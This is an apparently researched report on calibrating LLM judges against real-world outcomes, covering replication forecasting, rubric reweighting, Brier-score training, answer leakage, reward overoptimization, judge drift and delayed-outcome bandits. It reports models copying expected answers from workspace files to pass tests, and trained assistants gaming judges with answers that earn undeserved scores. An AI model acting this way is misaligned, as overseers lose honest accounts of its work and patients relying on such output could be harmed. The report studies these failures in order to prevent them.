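The gap between people and the second-round teams is only about as large as its standard error, and the two groups forecast different sets of claims. The preprint reports that the best second-round models matched or beat earlier efforts on the same claims, depending on the comparison. But the organisers say in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that automated prediction needs to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way to evaluate research.

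The released outcomes probably helped, but seven new teams also joined, and returning teams had time to improve their methods. A cleaner test would be to run the same model on the same claims with and without the first-round outcomes.

The third round shows that such gains can shrink. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25 on 41 claims from a project on health behaviour rather than from SCORE. The models still ranked claims fairly well. Of the highest-scored fifth of claims, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest fifth. But the claims that the models rated most likely to replicate did so far less often than predicted.

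The new replication rate was 46%, and the organisers suggest that teams had become used to the earlier rates of 52% and 55%. This can explain only part of the decline. Forecasts that are 10 points too high on average add 0.01 to the Brier score. That is enough to push a weak model past 0.25, but not to produce a very bad score. As in Afrin and Shihab's tests of borrowed corrections, probabilities that fit one kind of material can fit another badly.

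This competition seems to be the closest anyone has come to updating a judge from replication results, but it tested predictions about claims that people had published, not scores for another model's output. No published study appears to have recalibrated a judge of AI-written research on replications and then tested it on new replications.

### Which claims have outcomes

SCORE's replications aren't a representative sample of science as a whole, or even of the papers the project started with. The researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers and made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164. The early steps used random sampling, but the later ones depended on cost, time and whether a suitable team was available. Psychology made up 24% of the original papers and 35% of the completed replications.

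All the claims were also positive results from well-known journals. A laboratory judging thousands of AI-written plans needs to recognise the hopeless ones too, which rarely become published papers. This is another case of selective labels, and a larger programme of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

Replication results also become less useful as test questions once they are public. SCORE had not yet released the relevant outcomes when Chakravorti and colleagues ran their markets in 2023 or when the teams made their first-round forecasts. Now that the results are out, a newer model might reproduce them from its training data rather than predict them. They can still be used for training, but a fair test of that model needs replications whose results were unavailable to it.

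### Scoring research ideas before and after the experiment

Researchers can get outcomes for new ideas by carrying them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 expert researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. Random assignment prevented the researchers from choosing the ideas they preferred.

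*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed:

| Score | AI ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the research, the AI ideas led on expected effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they trailed by 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference was not statistically significant. A judge that perfectly imitated the first reviews would have favoured the AI ideas, whose advantage disappeared once someone tried them.

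The final measure here was a score from a second set of reviewers, not an experimental result. These reviewers had much better information because they could see what the experiments had found. But they could still be swayed by the writing, and they could disagree about how much a disappointing result mattered.

The way the AI system chose its ideas may explain part of the fall. It started with 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the most impressive few from such a large pool favours ideas that look better than they are. This resembles overoptimisation, except that the system selected ideas for their apparent quality instead of training a model to produce it.

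Other researchers use experimental results directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can predict which of two ideas for the same AI problem does better on a set of benchmarks. For example, the ideas might be two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, compared by how often each succeeds. Off-the-shelf models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when given retrieved papers. The researchers' own system chose correctly 63.6% of the time in a test of generalisation. Both off-the-shelf models are now well over a year old, so newer ones might do better.

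These outcomes are much easier to collect than replications. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small language models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. That is almost 29 times as many labels as the 402 replications behind the artificial market. Many pairs may share a leaderboard or a method, however, so the amount of independent evidence doesn't increase by the same factor.

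The clearest evidence that past results improve later predictions comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which covers more than 2,600 experiments on training and running AI models. When language models could use lessons from earlier experiments, the rank correlation between their predictions and actual results rose by 0.27 for changes they had not seen in the same setting. In a search limited to a fixed number of candidates, those lessons raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings raised it by 11.6%. Adding lessons could improve the rankings more than switching to another language model or allowing more reasoning.

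A model that ranks proposed experiments in this way works much like a judge, and this one learned from results rather than opinions. The average experiment took about 66 hours on one high-end chip, or about eight hours on a machine with eight of them. A laboratory with enough chips could collect thousands of outcomes in the time it takes a psychologist to recruit participants for one replication. But a higher benchmark score shows only that a change worked in that test, and another laboratory might not get the same improvement with different data or a larger model.

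## Updating the judge, and training models between updates

When an audit finds that scores and outcomes match poorly, the simplest fix is to fit a curve, for example by isotonic regression, that converts each score into an outcome rate. But the curve converts every 9 into the same rate, so it can't separate advice that keeps patients well from advice that sends them back to the hospital if the judge gives both a 9. The hospital then has to change the judge itself, through its instructions, rubric or training. Meanwhile, the assistant may continue training against the current judge, which can make that judge less accurate.

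### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Developers can revise a judge without training it. They collect cases it scored badly, work out what went wrong and edit its instructions, or have a second model do so. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports six rounds of this with a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. Each round tested one version of the instructions on 54 folders of code that already had reference scores.

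| Round | Change to the instructions | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limits on scores for one kind of memory fault | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limits for a second kind of memory fault | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

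The first five versions matched the reference score on 23 to 25 folders, and the sixth matched it on 28. Better definitions, limits and checks made no measurable difference, but having the judge write its reasons before its score helped. A language model produces text in order, so reasons written after the score can only justify it. The gain of three folders over the original is small, but it required no change to the rubric's wording.

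Senior engineers provided these reference scores for 15 of the folders, and a model tuned to match the engineers provided them for the other 39. With its revised instructions, the judge reached 80% agreement on the 15 folders that Wahi used for tuning but only 51.9% on all 54, which implies about 41% on the rest. Part of that gap may come from the different labels, but the revisions probably also fit the 15 folders too closely. Anyone who revises instructions this way needs a set of cases kept out of the revision.

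A single readmission is weak evidence, so a hospital that revises its judge from outcomes has to compare groups of patients. It could take 200 patients who were readmitted and 200 similar patients who stayed well, all of whom received advice that the judge scored 9. Faults that are clearly more common in the advice given to the readmitted patients are candidates for a new instruction for the judge.

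Errors in the records can also cause errors in the instructions. In a related loop, Wahi had a model revise the instructions of another model that checked contracts. Faulty software had recorded some clauses as acceptable although human reviewers had called them violations. When the checking model correctly flagged an agreement that lacked required tax clauses, the loop counted this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules. The same could happen if a hospital records patients as recovered when they have returned to a different hospital.

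In an early prototype, the revising model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained usable scores. The software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error then fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own scores had been. The loop therefore adopted the placeholder as the new rubric, and only a human check caught the mistake.

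### Changing the weights in the rubric

A rubric with separate criteria gives the hospital something more definite to adjust. Suppose its rubric awards 3 points for booking a follow-up appointment, 3 for checking the patient's medicines and 4 for a friendly tone. The audit compares how often patients returned when the advice met each criterion and when it didn't:

| Criterion | Returned, criterion met | Returned, not met | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
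|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up booked | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 3 | 6.7 |
| Medicines checked | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 3 | 3.3 |
| Friendly tone | 10% | 10% | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The new weights divide the ten points in proportion to the differences, so follow-up gets two thirds of them. Friendly advice that includes a medicines check but no booked follow-up drops from 7 points to 3.3. Curt advice that includes both rises from 6 to 10.

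The hospital needs many patients to distinguish such differences from chance. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, it needs about 880 patients per group to detect the difference for follow-up and about 3,500 per group for medicines. At 2,000 discharges a month, split evenly between the groups, that is about one month of patients for follow-up and three and a half for medicines, plus the 90-day wait. The criteria may also be correlated. If staff who book follow-ups also tend to check medicines, each difference includes part of the other's effect, so the hospital should estimate the effects of all the criteria together in one regression.

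More data won't help if different kinds of patients get different advice. Suppose half the patients are easier cases, with a 6% chance of returning whatever the advice, and the other half are harder cases, with a 14% chance. Appointments are easier to arrange for people who live nearby and have someone to drive them, so the easier patients get three quarters of them:

| | Follow-up booked | No follow-up |
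|---|---|---|
| Easier patients who returned | 45 of 750 (6%) | 15 of 250 (6%) |
| Harder patients who returned | 35 of 250 (14%) | 105 of 750 (14%) |
| All patients who returned | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

In this example, follow-up doesn't change any patient's chance of readmission, yet the audit shows the same gap, 8% against 12%, that led to follow-up getting two thirds of the weight. An assistant trained on the new rubric would learn to book appointments for everyone, which would raise its scores without changing readmissions. The hospital can avoid this mistake by comparing easier patients with easier ones and harder patients with harder ones, if its records show which patients are which. If they don't, the effect of follow-up is confounded with how hard the patients are, a common problem with treatment records, and the hospital needs some randomisation to separate the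 two.

Setting the weight for tone to zero also has a drawback. Patients may value a friendly tone for reasons unrelated to readmission, but training would no longer reward it, so the model could lose it. And no set of weights can account for something the rubric leaves out, such as whether the patient can afford the medicine.

### Training a judge to state probabilities

A more thorough change is to train the judge to forecast the outcome, and to reward it according to what happens. The reward has to make honesty the best policy. The Brier score, by which the organisers of the replication competition graded forecasts, does this. For a single forecast it is

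(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a patient's true chance of returning is q. The score that a forecaster can expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the one before it is zero only when p equals q. For a patient with a 10% risk, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while forecasts of 0% and 20% both have an expected score of 0.10. The absolute difference between p and y lacks this property. Under that measure, the honest forecast has an expected error of 0.18 and a forecast of 0% has only 0.10, so a judge would learn to forecast 0% for every risk below 50%. The average error in the artificial markets for replication had the same flaw.

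The term q(1 − q) also makes it risky to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0.09 on events with a 10% chance and 0.25 on coin tosses.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in this way on the outcomes of news events. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells such training. For each example, they collected news articles published up to a past date and generated a yes-or-no question about what would happen next. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, was given only those articles. A separate model with access to later articles established what had happened.

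The model answered each question four times, reasoning to a probability each time. Its reward was the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This also rewards honesty, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Giving 1% to something that then happens loses 4.6 points and giving it 0.1% loses 6.9, whereas a Brier score can't exceed 1. As with rubric rewards, training favoured the better of the four answers, so when an event happened, the highest forecast did best, even if it was far too high. Over 5,120 training examples such errors tend to cancel out, because forecasts that are too high score worse when the event doesn't happen.

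| Test questions | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| 500 generated like the training questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands. On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved by 27% and the calibration error halved. On the researchers' own questions, the Brier score improved by 19%. The trained model also beat a version of Qwen3 about seven times its size, which scored 0.211 on Metaculus. Before training, the model had done about as well as always answering 50%, so part of the gain is probably just less overconfidence.

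### Hiding the future, and how answers leak

Turtel and colleagues did not have to wait for these outcomes, because the events had already happened. They turned past events into forecasting questions by hiding everything published after the date of each question. A hospital could do the same with old records. It could give the judge each chart as it stood at discharge, along with the advice, and score the judge's forecast against the readmission record. Several years of outcomes could then serve as training data within days.

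This works only if the model has no other way to learn the hidden part. A model may remember an event from its own training data, so Turtel and colleagues used only events that were settled after Qwen3's training data ended. Documents can also reveal the answer. A web page with an old date may contain a recent correction, and a hospital may add a diagnosis code weeks after discharge but file it with the codes from the day of discharge. Epic's sepsis tool had this kind of fault because one of its inputs showed that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

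Models can even find the answers on the computer that runs the test. The contract-checking models that Wahi tested had a pass rate of 100% because they found files of earlier results in their workspace and copied the expected answers. Without the files, the rate was 68%. A mistake in the test exposed the copying, because the models gave the expected answer to a case where no honest reading could produce it. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score prompts an investigation.

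Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, had a harder filtering problem because they let their model search the web. They trained it on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, with one minus the Brier score as the reward. Every search result passed through three filters. The first blocked betting sites, the second removed material dated after the question's cutoff, and the third used another model, Claude Haiku, to discard whatever still seemed to reveal the answer. Such filters can also discard legitimate evidence. In one published run, the filters rejected two pages that the model tried to open, including an encyclopedia article about the 2018 American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal.

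On 265 later questions, the trained model's Brier score was 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.256. This lead is far too small to show which is better, since chance alone could easily produce an average gap of 0.006 if the two models' scores differed by about 0.1 on a typical question. Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those where the market price was between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored 0.189. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the trained model's lead grew to 0.007, but both models scored further above 0.25.

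These poor scores suggest that few answers leaked. Training also brought clearer gains, cutting the model's calibration error by 31% and raising the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly 100%. The model roughly matched Opus 4.5, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, at about 5% of the cost.

Lightning Rod claims a similar success with patients, in a post promoting its services. The company took a few hundred admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, and split each one at a point in time. It generated questions from the notes before that point, such as whether the patient would need a breathing tube, and answered them from the notes after it. This gave about 7,000 training examples. On 500 questions about other patients, its model scored 0.1453 and GPT-5 0.1457, practically a tie. A constant forecast of 24.8%, the average rate, scored 0.1996.

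The company acknowledges that general models' training data may have included this dataset or studies based on it. This could apply to GPT-5 and to gpt-oss-120b, the open model the company started from, although gpt-oss-120b did no better than the constant forecast before the extra training. These figures come from a seller that designed the test itself.

### Forecasting an event and judging an action

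Some of Lightning Rod's questions are about what doctors will do, such as whether they will start a drug. A model can answer these well by predicting how doctors behave, even if it can't predict whether the drug helps. Judging discharge advice is similar to working out whether a drug helps, because the judge has to estimate how much the advice changes a patient's chance of returning, whereas a forecaster only has to estimate the chance itself.

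The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose these are the true chances of returning:

| | Good advice | Poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patient | 25% | 30% |
| Healthy patient | 4% | 5% |

A judge that simply turned forecasts into scores would rate good advice for a frail patient far below poor advice for a healthy one. It should instead compare drafts for the same patient, as some training methods already do. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, for example, the algorithm compares 16 answers to one prompt. The patient's own risk is the same for all 16 answers, so it cancels out.

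That leaves the forecaster's estimate of the effect of the advice, but errors in this estimate barely change its Brier score. If half the patients are frail, and half of each group get good advice, a forecaster that ignored the advice would have a Brier score only 0.0003 worse than a perfect one. A forecaster that ignored frailty would score about 0.013 worse, or about 40 times as much. A developer could therefore train a forecaster that predicts readmissions very well but is useless for judging advice.

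Questions about public events largely avoid this problem. The answer being judged is the forecast, which usually has no effect on the event, so it can be scored directly against the outcome. The results on Metaculus questions therefore show that outcomes can be used to train a forecaster. To train a judge of actions, a hospital would also need data on comparable patients who received different advice, as it does when it reweights a rubric.

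### What happens when a model trains on the scores

Once the hospital has updated its judge, the assistant trains on the new scores and gradually learns to produce whatever the judge rewards by mistake. Developers had often seen scores rise while quality fell. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this effect grows.

Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model's judgments as the ground truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model while tracking the large one's score. Both scores rose at first, but later the large reward model's score fell while the small one's kept rising.

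The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the judge picks one. The true score then followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Roughly, α reflects how much real quality the judge detects, and β reflects how fast it fails on unfamiliar answers. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. When d is 3, which corresponds to the best of about 22,000, the true score is 0.75. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d in the formula, so quality falls more slowly as d increases.

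Gao and colleagues suggest that much of the fall comes from answers unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger judges and more labels reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, judges of every size did little better than chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a judge on a few hundred readmissions, which are much noisier than those labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to a formula of this kind and reports a fit of 97% to 99%. It also uses a large model's preferences as the truth.

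Newer judges that reason before they score have not solved the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which a large reference judge stood in for the truth. Judges that scored without reasoning first led to the same pattern as in 2022. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from the reference judge, but they did so by learning to produce answers that didn't deserve them. These answers also fooled another model that grades a public benchmark.

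A second, stronger judge may therefore share the fault it is meant to catch, whereas real-world outcomes are much harder to game. An audit before training might not have revealed the problem either. After the researchers tuned both kinds of judge, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the reference judge than in the results of training models on their scores.

### How long a judge stays accurate

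A judge can also become less accurate when developers replace the model it grades. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues trained judges to tell correct from incorrect answers to mathematics problems, using every combination of three base models and three training methods. All nine judges did worse on newer models' answers than on the older models' answers they had trained on, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained instead on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than the original judges. They also remained usable on the older models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the original judges.

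The newer models in this study were at most nine months newer than the older ones. They were also stronger, so their mistakes may have been harder to spot regardless of age. Unfamiliar questions could hurt a judge's performance more than newer models could. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they had not trained on, by up to 10.2 points. A hospital that upgrades its assistant and opens a new ward in the same month could face both problems.

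Meta has published figures from a judge in regular use. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its main judge learned from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers retrained it every four to six weeks in late 2024, adding a new batch of labels each time. The table shows how often each version agreed with the annotators, where guessing would give 50%:

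| Judge trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September judge lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing by the next batch. A likelier explanation than steady ageing is that each batch has its own peculiarities, and a judge does well on the batches it has trained on. If the judge had been ageing steadily, it would have done worse on the December batch than on the October one, but it did not. Meta could supply labels from the current batch within weeks because they were opinions, whereas a hospital that wanted outcomes would be a season behind.

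Meta could also measure one outcome in seven days. It gave each new version to a random group of users and compared how many of them used it and how much. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch improved on their predecessors. The exception was version 12. On users' conversations, the judge rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet the amount of use fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testing, the judge rated the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time.

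Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a sign of overoptimisation and aim for about 60%. More use doesn't mean users are better off, but the method could apply to other outcomes. A hospital could use its first audits to learn how far scores can rise before readmissions stop falling, then stop training at that score until the next audit.

A correction may also stop working if a model trains for longer than the developers tested. The 2025 paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes correcting faulty rewards in simulated environments and then training new models on the repaired rewards. These worked well in simulations of traffic control and a pandemic, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, the model's performance deteriorated when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair. The researchers advise using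 the same number of training steps for the repair and for training the new model.

How much the judged model has changed is therefore a better measure of a judge's age than calendar time. A hospital's judge may still be adequate after a year if the hospital doesn't change its assistant and its patients stay much the same, but it may be out of date within a week if the assistant trains every night.

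Gao and colleagues estimated how much frequent refreshing would help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh judge for each stage. By their formula for reinforcement learning, the final true score rises by

β × d × log k

Going from one judge to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The researchers assumed that each new judge is as good as the first and that the distances add up, but they didn't test the result. They also assumed fresh labels for the current model's answers, which aren't available when the outcome takes 90 days to arrive.

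In the meantime, developers can retrain the judge on the labels they already have. Ideally they would do this after every change to the model, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that this would take too much computing. Its method retrains the judge at intervals on the original labels, with importance weights that favour answers the current model is likely to write. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that pair counts six times. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, this worked better than standard training and needed no new labels.

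A hospital could use the same method to give more weight to outcomes from January's advice when that advice resembles what the assistant writes in April. But if the assistant almost never wrote advice like April's in January, a few patients with very large weights would determine the result.

Another approach updates the judge continuously. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to the internal state of the model being trained. This state differs noticeably between normal and overoptimised answers. In one example, an ordinary reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. An adaptive judge might detect such a habit as it develops, but it still receives no data on what happens to patients.

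### Updates to medical software

Regulation may also limit how often a hospital or its supplier can update a judge. In the United States, software that counts as a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

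Refitting a judge to new outcomes every quarter, with a fixed test and pass mark, would suit such a plan. Rewriting the rubric in response to audit findings would be harder to include, because nobody can describe the changes beforehand. Whether the rules apply depends on how the hospital uses the judge. A judge that only helps developers compare assistants is less likely to count as a device than one that decides which advice a patient receives.

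## How far delay still limits learning

Even if regulators let the hospital refit its judge every quarter, each refit will use outcomes from advice that is at least 90 days old. Including more patients would give the hospital more outcomes, but the advice behind them would be just as old. To learn faster, the hospital needs an earlier measurement that reliably stands in for the outcome.

### More outcomes, but not newer ones

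The invented hospital needs about 16.5 months to compare two assistants with readmission rates of 10% and 9%, including three months for the last patient's record to arrive. Ten such hospitals that pooled their data would need about 4.4 months, and a hundred would need 3.1. More hospitals would barely shorten the wait, because the last record would still take three months.

Old outcomes become a problem when the assistant keeps changing. Suppose its developer releases a new version every 30 days, starting with A on day 0. The records of A's first patients are complete on day 90, when the hospital has just installed D, the third release after A. The records of A's last patients are complete on day 120, when E comes out.

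The best available model changes quickly, although few hospitals would switch models every month. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability and tracks how long each model stays at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Only two of them, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, led for more than 90 days. A hospital that always used the leading model would therefore usually replace it before the record of even the model's first patient was complete.

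Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so clear changes are less frequent. The steps between leaders have also become smaller, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, so outcomes from one model are more likely to still be informative about the next. A hospital can also keep the same assistant. After two years, it will have 21 months of complete outcomes for that assistant, but it will have missed two years of improvements.

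Delay limits learning most when the world is also changing. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) describes two extremes. If feedback takes D rounds to arrive and the world changes abruptly every D rounds, all feedback is obsolete on arrival and learning is impossible. If the world follows fixed probabilities, the delay adds only about D rounds' worth of poor choices in total.

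### What an early signal can save

Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions and sees only the result of that action. Researchers usually measure failure by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from always using the best action. Suppose the hospital tries ten templates for discharge advice on 1,000 patients, and 100 patients are readmitted. If using the best template for everyone would have led to 80 readmissions, the regret is 20.

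Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, add an early signal to this problem. The learner picks one of K actions and immediately sees one of S possible signals. The loss arrives d rounds later. They prove how fast regret must grow over T rounds in the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Link from signal to outcome | Regret grows as |
|---|---|
| Stable (each signal keeps the same average loss) | √((K + min(S, d)) × T) |
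| Free to change in any way | √((K + d) × T) |

The second rate is the same as for a learner that gets no signal. With 10 actions, 20 signals and a delay of 1,000 rounds, the first rate contains √30 and the second √1,010, so a stable link reduces regret by a factor of about 5.8.

Their algorithm makes this saving by reusing recorded outcomes. For each signal, the learner waits for real outcomes and records them until it has about d. After that, whenever the signal appears, the learner immediately uses the average past loss, adjusted slightly downwards, as if it were the actual result. With a fixed delay, it waits for real outcomes in at most 2 × S × d rounds, however long the process continues.

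These early waits also add to the learner's losses, by about d√S in the worst case, according to Esposito and colleagues. In that case, a new signal appears for d rounds in a row, so the learner has to keep acting before it can learn what the signal means. The same happens with each of the other signals in turn, until all S have appeared. In the example above, the early signal offers no guaranteed benefit until about round 20,000, and the full factor of 5.8 takes roughly 670,000 rounds. These figures are probably far too pessimistic for a hospital where every kind of signal appears in the first week, because the hospital could learn about all of them during the same 90 days.

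In simulations with four actions, three signals and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, the algorithm did much better than one that ignored the signals. Its advantage shrank as the researchers increased the number of signals from 4 to 12. With 14 signals and a delay of only four rounds, using the signals increased regret, because learning what they meant took longer than waiting for the outcomes.

The formulas also show why, without a useful early signal, more patients can't make up for a delay. In that case, the average regret per patient depends almost entirely on d/T. In the hospital, d is the number of patients who go home before the first outcome arrives, about 6,000. If ten hospitals pool their data, d rises to 60,000, but T is also ten times as large, so the ratio after a year is still 90/365. With a stable signal, the main term is √((K + S)/T), which falls as more patients take part, so the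 hospital benefits from having more patients once it has learned what the signal means.

In *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) find a similar saving for a learner that makes predictions instead of choosing actions. In their example, an online shop wants to predict whether a customer will finish an e-book within 90 days. A day after the purchase, the shop can already see how far the customer has read.

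A shop that uses this signal can learn once, from old purchases, how often customers who reach a certain page on the first day go on to finish. For each new book, it then only has to learn how far customers get on the first day, instead of waiting 90 days as it would without the signal. With N books and a delay of D predictions, its regret grows with D + N, compared with D × N for a shop that ignores the signal, leaving out the number of possible signals and some logarithms. For 50 books and a delay of 1,000 predictions, D + N is 1,050 and D × N is 50,000.

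The first shop's regret multiplies this way only when the books arrive in an awkward order, such as when a popular new book needs thousands of predictions before anyone can finish it. If the books arrive at random from an unchanging mix, both shops' regret grows with D + N. A hospital that switches all its patients to a new assistant on one day is much closer to the awkward case.

Both papers assume that the action affects the outcome only through the signal. Under this assumption, two books whose readers make the same progress on the first day have the same chance of being finished, even if one is a thriller and the other a tax manual. Mann and colleagues also tested less reliable signals. When a quarter of the signals were random noise, the two-part method still did better than the direct method in the awkward case. When all of them were noise, it did much worse in most cases.

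The early signals weren't always informative enough on real data, such as whether a software project would have at least three updates in the next three weeks. So the researchers added a correction that learns directly from each item's own outcomes. This version beat both the direct method and the plain two-part method. A hospital could likewise use an early signal for speed and correct it as outcomes arrive.

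### When training breaks the signal

A judge's score is also an early signal. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values and arrives within seconds. For the hospital to evaluate later assistants without waiting, each score would always have to go with the same readmission rate. The hospital could then learn those rates from one set of outcomes and apply them to every later assistant. Applying these theorems to judges is an inference, because they are about abstract choices and book recommendations.

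Two pieces of advice with the same score can affect readmission differently, and training on the scores can change the readmission rate that goes with each score. Suppose half of patients get advice that scores 9, and 7% of them are readmitted. The other half get advice that scores 5, and 13% of them are readmitted, so the overall rate is 10%. The hospital then trains the assistant on the judge's scores until 90% of its advice scores 9. Based on the old rates, the hospital expects overall readmissions to fall to 7.6%. But the assistant has learned to write polished advice that earns a 9 without helping patients, and 10% of the patients who get a 9 are now readmitted. The rate for a 5 is still 13%, so the overall rate is 10.3%, slightly worse than before.

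In Esposito and colleagues' terms, training moves the judge from the case where the link is stable towards the case where the signal is useless, though probably not all the way. Their worst case allows the link to change arbitrarily from one round to the next, whereas overoptimisation usually sets in gradually, and a score of 2 may still be a sign of bad advice long after a 9 has stopped being a sign of good advice. In one respect, though, training could be worse than the case they studied. They assume that the changes don't depend on the learner's choices, but a model in training responds directly to what the judge rewards.

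Training less between audits would keep the link more stable, but the assistant would also improve more slowly.

### Early clinical signs

A sign in a patient's own body or behaviour is harder to fake than a judge's score. In AIDS treatment, for example, doctors can measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood and the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, well before they can compare death rates. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives these measurements as an example of early signs that researchers could combine into a surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome.

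To build one, the hospital would use old records to estimate how often patients with each combination of early signs returned. It would then observe the same signs in patients advised by a new assistant and predict their readmission rate. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) names the two main assumptions. Surrogacy means that once the early signs are known, the choice of assistant makes no further difference to the outcome. Comparability means that the signs predict the outcome in the new patients as they did in the old ones.

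Suppose nurses phone patients a week after discharge to ask whether they have collected their medicines. In the old records, 8% of patients who had collected them returned to hospital, compared with 16% of those who had not. Half of the old assistant's patients collected their medicines, so 12% returned overall. With a new assistant, 75% collect them, so the hospital predicts that 10% will return. It has this prediction about three weeks before the next monthly release.

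But suppose the new assistant also leaves out the warning signs that should bring a patient back early, so minor problems become serious. The readmission rates might then rise to 10% for patients who collected their medicines and 18% for those who didn't. The overall rate would still be 12%, so the new assistant would be no better than the old one. The phone call couldn't reveal this, because it covered only medicines.

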